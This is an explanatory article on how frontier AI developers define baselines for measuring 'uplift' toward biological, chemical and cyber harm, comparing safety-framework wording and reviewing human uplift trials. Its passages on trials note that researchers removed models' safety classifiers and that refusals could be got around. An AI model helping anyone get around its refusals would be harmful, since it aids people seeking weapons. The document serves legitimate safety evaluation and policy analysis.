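# Reference baselines for measuring uplift in frontier AI capability thresholds

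## What is uplift, and why does it need a baseline?

In AI safety, uplift is the gain in what a person or group can do with an AI model, compared with a stated alternative. People mostly use the term about severe harm, such as how much closer a model brings someone to building a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. Large AI developers have made commitments that depend on uplift in their safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or further review. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

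The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a representative threshold in *Frontier Capability Assessments*: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether help is significant can only be judged by comparison with the help those people already have. Someone with a basic technical background has access to a search engine, a library and quite possibly an older chatbot. A baseline defines this existing help by specifying the people, their resources and the date.

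Some safety rules need no baseline. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a limit of this kind, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, a risk threshold. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but recommend that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of the risk from AI models are too unreliable. Capabilities are easier to test, but they are an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared.

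### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, as opposed to total (or absolute) risk. The idea is older than AI policy. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The idea of measuring a model's risk against a baseline entered AI policy through an argument about open models, whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. In the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) wrote that the critical question was the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) spread the idea and turned the question into a method in a longer paper, *On the Societal Impact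 of Open Foundation Models*. They were partly motivated by a dispute over biology. Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and the same information is already on the public internet. Two researchers could accept both facts and reach opposite conclusions about the danger, because neither had said what they were comparing the model with.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, including the malicious actors and their resources, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences before looking for evidence of added risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could respond to the added risk and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they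 judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers had long had automated tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, since open models let non-experts do what had once taken skill with Photoshop.

Governments quickly adopted the idea. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) built its 2024 report on open models around marginal risk, after commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had urged it to. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from non-AI technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from open models already released. A risk that open and closed models shared equally therefore did not count, however large it was.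 NTIA recognized the danger in this and added that the existence of equally unsafe systems elsewhere does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

Kapoor and colleagues' original definition of marginal risk leaves the choice of baseline open. It allows comparison with closed models, pre-existing technologies or "other relevant reference points", including hypothetical ones. That is reasonable for a general method, but it means the same open model can carry almost no marginal risk compared with a closed rival and a great deal compared with web search.

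Uplift is narrower than marginal risk because it concerns what a person can do, not the harm society can expect. To estimate marginal risk from uplift, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift data with the number of potential actors, the likelihood that they pursue harmful goals and their chance of success under real-world conditions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead starts by estimating the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much risk using the models adds.

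### The formula

Let A be an actor, B the resources that actor already has, and M the tested model. Uplift compares the probability that A succeeds at some task with B plus M against the probability that A succeeds with B alone. One can subtract or divide:

$$U_{\text{difference}} = P(\text{success} \mid A, B+M) - P(\text{success} \mid A, B)$$

$$U_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid A, B+M)}{P(\text{success} \mid A, B)}$$

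Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with internet search, and 15% complete it with search plus the model. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 3. On an easier task, the figures might be 50% and 60%. The difference is still 10 points, but the ratio falls to 1.2.

The better form depends on the use. If a thousand people attempt the task, the model produces a hundred extra successes in either case, so anyone estimating harm wants the difference. The sample risk threshold from Koessler and colleagues uses a difference, requiring that the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

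Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio. It has no units, so it works equally well for accuracy, speed or a quality score, and readers can understand "five times better" without training. They suggest that researchers plan trials around the smallest effect that would worry them, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. But if more than one person in five succeeds without the model, the success rate cannot rise fivefold, even if everyone succeeds with the model.

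The ratio also fails when nobody succeeds unaided, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a sign of a novel capability, one that turns an incapable person into a viable threat and so deserves the closest scrutiny. This seems right in principle, but zero successes in a small trial group do not establish that the probability of success is zero. If the true success rate were 14%, a group of 20 people would still have no successes about 5% of the time.

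Uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some trials find no improvement from access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, apply the word to any increase in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute associates it with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human actor.

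### Four choices inside a baseline

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the baselines developers use as human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models, and finds no shared baseline across organisations. These are not really alternatives, because they specify different things. An earlier state of the world is a date, a previous model is a resource somebody could use, and human performance is usually a level to reach. A developer has to settle the date, the resources and the level, as well as whose ability is at stake, before the formula yields a number that anyone can interpret.

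**The reference actor**, A, is the kind of person or group whose ability the test measures, usually a novice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) pairs phishing with the lowest class of attacker it models and ransomware against small firms with a higher one. Researchers can seldom recruit the people they worry about. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed instead use students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of a real adversary. The actor is also defined by skill with AI. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but possibly a lot for the same person after six months of practice.

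**The comparator resources**, B, are the tools and information the actor has without the tested model, M. Studies of weapons and cyber risk usually use internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though some trials give participants other software or access to human experts. Earlier AI models and rival models also count, since the actor could use them instead. Adding a strong one to B will usually shrink the measured uplift of M, even though M is unchanged.

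**The date** is the point in time that B describes. "Internet search" in 2021 and "internet search" in 2026 are different tools, because search engines now return AI-written answers alongside their links. A fixed baseline uses what was available at a past date, while a moving baseline uses whatever is available now, often including other AI models. The available tools can change even during one study. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reports that developers launched four new frontier models while a single biology trial was running. A fixed baseline can become outdated, and a moving one permits risk creep, in which the total risk grows by steps that each look small.

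**The yardstick** is the level a developer compares the result with, and it is not part of the formula. It might be a minimum ratio, a number of percentage points or the performance of an expert. Most of the confusion about experts arises because they can fill two roles. They are the actors when a study compares virologists who have the model with virologists who lack it, and the yardstick when a study checks whether novices with the model perform as well as a virologist. These tests can give different results. In the case above, novices went from 5% to 15%. If experts manage 60%, the assisted novices fall far short of the expert yardstick, and a developer relying on it could report a reassuring result even though the novices' success rate had tripled.

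The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that using an expert baseline assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as capabilities approach expert level. An expert baseline also needs to specify whether the human has AI assistance. Many capability thresholds that refer to expert-level work leave this open, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines and found existing methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm conclusions about how models and people differ.

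### Benchmarks, red-teaming and trials

Developers draw on three main kinds of evidence about thresholds, and only controlled human trials have a proper comparison group built in.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model completes without a human partner. They are quick to run, and developers use them for what the Frontier Model Forum calls relative capability assessments. For example, if a new model scores consistently lower on biology than one already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new model is acceptable too. Developers also compare benchmark scores with those of human experts. But no benchmark measures what a person could have done without the model, so any conclusion about uplift must be inferred from how well the model performs on its own.

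In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and judge the results. People are involved, but generally as assessors. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Google exercise in which domain experts judged whether Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. The results are useful, but they don't show how many of the answers a determined person could have found with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues write that red-team reports rarely include a counterfactual baseline.

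In a controlled human trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the tested model, and the control group, which works without it, provides the baseline. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, 15 were randomised trials with at least two groups. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person may only have been relaying its output.

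Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference between the groups to the model, provided the control group does not use it. Researchers still have to choose the baseline. A trial with a search-only control group measures uplift over search for those participants at that date, not uplift over last year's chatbot. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish a control condition, which is the comparison within one study, from a baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time.

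Trials are also slow. METR estimates that a rigorous one takes many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. Until recently, companies could partly avoid this problem because models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, which helped to rule out risk. Better models have weakened that argument, but direct comparisons have not become routine. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations fail to measure models systematically against existing tools and proprietary models.

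## Which baselines do developers' safety frameworks name?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the biological thresholds in the frameworks that developers had published by May of that year. Most were slight variations on one threshold, which a model meets if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum saw a consensus on this "non-expert uplift" threshold but said the right baseline for it was still unsettled.

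Developers agree on the actor (A in the uplift formula) but not on the comparator resources (B). "Other available resources" could mean a library and a search engine, or it could include a powerful model that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have defined the phrase in different ways, and some have left it out.

### The versions in force in December 2026

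According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic became the first developer to pilot one that year. Companies revise these documents often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's earlier framework the same month. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a February revision of a 2025 text, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dates from 30 June. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from early 2025.

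OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds called High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. In May 2026 the company added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework sorts models into risk tiers and is unrelated to Microsoft's document of the same name. It did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement was still "the foundation" of its approach.

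OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's newer document also covers a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. But OpenAI uses almost the same sentence in both documents for its main biological threshold.

OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting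 had already begun. In September, OpenAI was still assessing Astra against the conditions it had published in April 2025.

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

OpenAI's baseline for biology and chemistry is unusually specific. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if it goes beyond what novices would have with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI is concerned that such a model would make terror attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent.

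The fixed date has a clear advantage because progress by other developers cannot shrink the measured uplift. If a chatbot from 2024 already gives a novice most of the help that a new model gives, all of the new model's help still counts as uplift, because neither existed in 2021.

However, this baseline gets harder to reproduce every year. Search engines have changed, and today's trial participants bring knowledge and habits they picked up from chatbots. The phrase "unlimited access" is also somewhat ambiguous. It presumably covers expensive and specialist tools, but OpenAI doesn't list the tools or say how long the novice has to use them.

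OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 2021. The closest it comes is in its rules for deciding which risks to track, which require a risk to be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, or at that cost, with existing tools but without frontier AI. OpenAI's example of existing tools is those "available as of 2021". The year therefore seems to stand for the world before capable chatbots, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This is an inference, and 2021 is only an example in the tracking rule but a fixed term in the threshold. The same framework uses 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research.

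In the Frontier Governance Framework, the 2021 test marks the second of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The first tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, or minor uplift to experts, and OpenAI attaches no year to that comparison. Because search results now include AI-written answers, a model could offer little advantage over a search engine in 2026 but a large one over the tools of 2021, and so fit both tiers. OpenAI presumably intends the higher tier to apply in such cases, but the tier descriptions do not specify this.

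The company's illustration of the second tier adds another comparison, again without specifying a year. It describes information similar to what someone would get from talking to a subject-matter expert, and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. An assessor who works from the illustration could measure something quite different from one who works from the definition.

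The highest biological thresholds name no baseline. A model reaches Critical, or the third tier, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. The first condition arguably needs a baseline, since an expert may be able to do part of the work unaided, but the second does not because no person is involved.

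### How Anthropic's baseline changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, compared the risk of catastrophic misuse with a baseline without AI, such as search engines or textbooks. The second version, from October 2024, added a reference year. Through its last revision, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the main weapons threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline was what such people could do with 2023-level online resources, one year of time and funding.

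Anthropic gave no reason for choosing 2023. It is the year of the company's first policy, which may be all there is to it.

The two years between OpenAI's date and Anthropic's matter because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both online in 2023. If they count as "online resources", the unaided novice has a chatbot, and a new model will show less uplift than it would if the novice had little more than a search engine.

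The year of time and funding also makes the baseline more demanding. Someone with a funded year could take courses, make mistakes and try again, and would probably get much further in a difficult science than someone with a free weekend and a search engine. A model would therefore provide less uplift over this baseline. An assessor who uses OpenAI's wording has to choose how much time to allow, and the choice could matter as much as the difference between 2021 and 2023.

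Anthropic then rebuilt the policy in version 3.0 (February 2026). Early versions set capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version instead opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports. Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

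In version 3.4, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons names no comparator. The central idea is still significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, but the 2023 resources and the year of funded work are gone from the text. (For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic has a separate threshold about whether a model can substitute for specialists.)

The wording allows three readings, so it does not show that Anthropic lowered its standard. An assessor could continue to use 2023 as the baseline, or could compare the model with everything available in 2026, including rival models. A literal reading, with no comparator, would make the threshold stricter, because it counts all the help a model gives, including help that a search engine would have given anyway. These readings can lead to opposite results for the same model.

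Even the relatively precise wording of version 2 of Anthropic's policy described only part of what the company was checking. In *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The company instead kept a list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared the list only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. There are good reasons to keep such a list private.

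### Comparisons with whatever is publicly available

Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to a model that gives expert-level, interactive instruction and so provides material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The uplift must be enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool but sets no date for the baseline.

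"Available" most naturally means available when Amazon tests the model, so the baseline changes over time. Amazon's wording does not exclude rivals' public chatbots or models that anyone can download, although its example suggests that the company had simpler tools in mind. If the baseline includes them, the threshold becomes harder to reach each time another developer releases a better model.

Microsoft removes this ambiguity. The 2025 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns "significant capability uplift" to an actor who wants to develop and deploy a weapon of this kind. Microsoft judges a model's overall risk partly by its uplift over currently available tools and information, expressly including open-weight models. The February 2026 revision keeps the phrase "significant capability uplift".

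Including open-weight models in the baseline makes practical sense because a malicious actor can download one, and its developer can't reliably take it back. A search-only baseline would credit Microsoft's model with some help that the actor could get elsewhere. But including them also makes the baseline depend on the least cautious developer. If someone releases a dangerous open-weight model, Microsoft's next model may show little uplift over it, even though both would help a novice build a weapon. Some frameworks also have separate clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them.

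Meta used the most demanding comparison in its original *Frontier AI Framework*. The company started with catastrophic outcomes, worked out scenarios that could lead to them, and set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. The scenarios covered state and non-state actors and distinguished high-skill from low-skill actors. A model that uniquely enabled a scenario fell into the top risk category, and one that gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it fell into the category below.

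"Uniquely" implies a comparator without naming one. If an actor can carry out the scenario by some other means, the model has not uniquely enabled it. In the formula, the probability of success must be close to zero without the model and appreciably higher with it. A model that triples a novice's chance of success, from 5% to 15%, would not qualify on a strict reading because some novices were already succeeding, though the lower category could still cover it.

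Meta's uniqueness condition is related to OpenAI's "net new" rule, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI uses the rule to decide which kinds of risk deserve a threshold, then measures each model by a separate test. Meta put uniqueness into the threshold itself, so the condition applied separately to every model. A second model with the same abilities as one already on the market would have trouble meeting it. Meta's replacement framework keeps the structure of outcomes and scenarios, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as significantly updated and more rigorous.

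### Thresholds without a comparator

Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds safeguards. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The threshold does not specify a baseline for measuring the uplift or the additional harm.

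Google DeepMind's threshold also differs from the others because it refers to expected harm. This makes it close to what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, although it doesn't give a number. To apply it, an assessor needs a comparator and an estimate of the number of attackers, so two assessors could agree entirely about how much a model helps a novice and still disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

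Version 3.1 added a second kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. When a threshold names no comparator, Google DeepMind also has to use its own judgement to choose the baseline.

xAI has mostly avoided uplift. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) proposed cut-off scores on benchmarks. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory skills in virology. The draft gave 15% as an example of a cut-off and listed 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists, as a reference. This is an expert yardstick, so it leaves open what a novice could do with or without the model. The 15% was also a placeholder, as xAI planned to choose its benchmarks and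 thresholds later.

In the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI recognised that models without safeguards could lower the barrier to entry for people who want to develop weapons. But its condition for release was that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This measures how well the safeguards work, rather than how much the model adds to what a search engine provides, so a very capable model would pass if it nearly always refused. The June 2026 framework sorts model behaviours into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities.

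The table compares the main wordings for biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have updated their frameworks since the 2025 versions it quotes.

| Developer and version | Reference actor | Comparator resources | Date | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (repeated May 2026) | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of the time | 2021 | Meaningful |
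| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Online resources, one year of time and funding | 2023 | Significant |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | None | Significant |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | None | None | None for uplift; harm must be severe |
| Meta, 2025 | State and non-state actors, high or low skill | Implied: any other means | None | Uniquely enable |
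| Microsoft, February 2025 | Any actor seeking a weapon | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Current | Significant |
| Amazon, 2025 | Non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools | None | Material |
| xAI, August 2025 | Bad actors | None | None | None; limit on restricted queries answered |

### Cyber thresholds

For cyberattacks, developers more often describe what a model can do by itself. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, for example, name no baseline for comparison. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems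 without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from only a high-level goal.

This makes a threshold quicker to apply. With Astra, for example, OpenAI reached its conclusion after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, without needing a control group.

But these thresholds depend on a date. A "reasonably hardened" target is one with good defences by the standards of the time, and those standards rise as defenders adopt better tools, including AI. Similarly, if other AI tools have already removed a bottleneck, it is no longer "existing", and a new model with the same abilities removes nothing. OpenAI gives no year for either term, although it gives one for biology in the same table.

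The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to an uplift test. Its second cyber tier repeats most of the High threshold but adds that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This specifies who receives the uplift, which the Preparedness Framework's version does not. It still doesn't specify a baseline, and a small criminal group that already uses AI tools would be a very different baseline from one that doesn't.

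Amazon and Microsoft use the same comparators for cyber risk as for weapons, but Amazon's actor changes from a non-expert to someone moderately skilled, such as a person with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft refers to any actor who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The thresholds that the Future of Life Institute lists for Anthropic in 2025 include none for cyber misuse.

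In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, one cyber level applied to models that significantly assisted high-impact attacks and cut the overall cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more. This specified the size of the change, but not whose costs were being measured or what tools the attacker already had. In September 2025, the company replaced the numerical threshold with uplift sufficient for additional expected harm at a severe scale.

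| Developer and version | Reference actor | Comparator resources | Date | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | None | None, but refers to "existing bottlenecks" | None | None |
| OpenAI, Tier 2, May 2026 | Small organisations | None, but refers to "existing bottlenecks" | None | Substantial |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | None | None | Sufficient for severe harm |
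| Meta, 2025 | State and non-state actors, high or low skill | Implied: any other means | None | Uniquely enable |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Any actor seeking to carry out highly disruptive attacks | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Current | Significant |
| Amazon, 2025 | Moderately skilled actor | Other publicly available research or tools | None | Material |
| xAI, August 2025 | Bad actors | None | None | None; limit on restricted queries answered |

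### How much uplift is "meaningful"?

Even a complete baseline does not specify how large the uplift over it must be. Developers usually describe the size with an adjective, but they do not share a common scale. Amazon requires stronger safeguards at "material" uplift, while OpenAI's lowest cyber tier already includes models that may provide "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods. Amazon's threshold may well be higher than OpenAI's lowest tier despite the shared word, because Amazon also requires that the uplift enable the actor to find new, high-value flaws and automate attacks on them.

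How much uplift a threshold requires often depends more on the outcome it names than on the adjective it uses. OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance has to enable a novice to create a known threat, and Amazon's "material" uplift has to let a non-expert produce and deploy a weapon reliably. A model that raised novices' chance of success from almost zero to one in five would plausibly have given meaningful assistance, but few people would call that success rate reliable.

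In practice, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The threshold itself does not include these scores. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs them against other evidence, which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, and then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI describes the tests as proxies, so a model can reach the indicative score even if no one has compared novices who use it with novices who have only the tools of 2021.

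OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even though it had no direct evidence that they had. This policy lets the company add safeguards before it has measured any uplift or decided how much is meaningful.

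## What have trials against internet search found?

Trials with an internet-only control group measure uplift directly, and their results so far depend heavily on the task. People writing plans or answering questions have done considerably better with recent AI models than with the internet alone. Novices doing practical laboratory work have gained much less, possibly nothing. But there have been few laboratory trials, and the only large one tested models from mid-2025.

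### How a trial works

The research organisation Active Site ran the large laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes each step in detail. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that does not cause disease.

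The researchers recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they fit the "basic technical background" in many capability thresholds fairly well. Before learning which group they were in, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models. Without the course, the results might have reflected their inexperience at writing prompts.

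An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to work with AI and 76 to work without it, using random numbers from a public source that nobody could tamper with. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and motivation, but it can't remove the effect of expectations, because people know whether they are using a chatbot. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed worry that results partly reflect what participants believe AI can do.

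The control group had search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' laptops and on the network, including the AI-written summaries above search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post, and they had no email or messaging. The AI group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In the uplift formula, the control group had B and the AI group had B plus M. Some trials have more than two groups. Amazon's, for example, had three.

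Scoring is more objective in laboratory trials than in planning trials. Active Site's staff measured each sample against numerical criteria without knowing which group it came from. In planning trials, experts grade written plans against a rubric (a detailed marking scheme), which leaves more room for judgement.

The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not later pick whichever result looked best. This outcome was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks, with dropouts counted as failures. Researchers usually report such a result with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The interval is wide when the trial is small or few people succeed. A "non-significant" result then means only that chance could explain the difference, and a large uplift may still fit the data.

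### The 2024 studies

OpenAI published one of the first controlled studies, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Some used only the internet, and others also had a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Graders scored their answers to questions about creating a biological threat for accuracy and completeness, each on a ten-point scale. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

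In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), 36 participants with different levels of expertise planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only group, average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and RAND found no significant difference. Participants worked in teams, so the study had far fewer plans to compare than participants.

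The RAND participants also used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. The study therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, whereas OpenAI tried to measure model ability with fewer safeguards. Both are legitimate aims, but a null result with a model that refuses is weak evidence of what someone could do after getting around the refusals.

These studies gave reasonable grounds for thinking that the models of 2023 added little to a search engine, but they weren't conclusive even at the time. OpenAI's results all pointed towards some uplift, and neither study was large enough to detect a modest effect.

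### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with its trial of the Claude 4 models, which gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it compared that July.

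Anthropic reported that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) called these results an important update to the earlier null finding, since models had improved substantially since late 2023. The company had already strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific backgrounds.

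Ratios of this kind compare scores on a rubric, while the uplift formula compares probabilities of success. A plan can score two and a half times as high as another and still have no chance of working. Deloitte's staff questioned both Claude 4 models directly and found that they still made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding.

Anthropic's later trials recorded such errors systematically. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the company asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. The rubric included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure. Anthropic decided before the trial that either an average score more than twice the control group's or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal. The average score was 1.97 times the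 control group's, and the average number of critical failures was above 4.5.

That was very close to the threshold. The groups had 10 and 11 people, so replacing a single participant could have moved the ratio past 2. Anthropic said that its thresholds were highly conservative and that it might revise them.

Anthropic had revised them by April 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with a new model. The trial again used biologists with doctorates. Six had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group and averaged 4.3 critical failures. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked.

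An average of 4.3 would have met November's limit of 4.5, but Anthropic now called a result notable only if the average fell below 1.8. A good argument for the stricter limit is that even one critical failure is probably enough to ruin a protocol. Anthropic still reports the comparison with the internet control group, but no longer uses it to decide whether a result is notable. The limit is now an absolute number of errors, which would be the same whatever a search engine could provide.

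In this trial, no one in any group produced a working protocol. People with the model made fewer mistakes, but converting that into a probability of harm requires further assumptions.

### What Anthropic's newer system cards report

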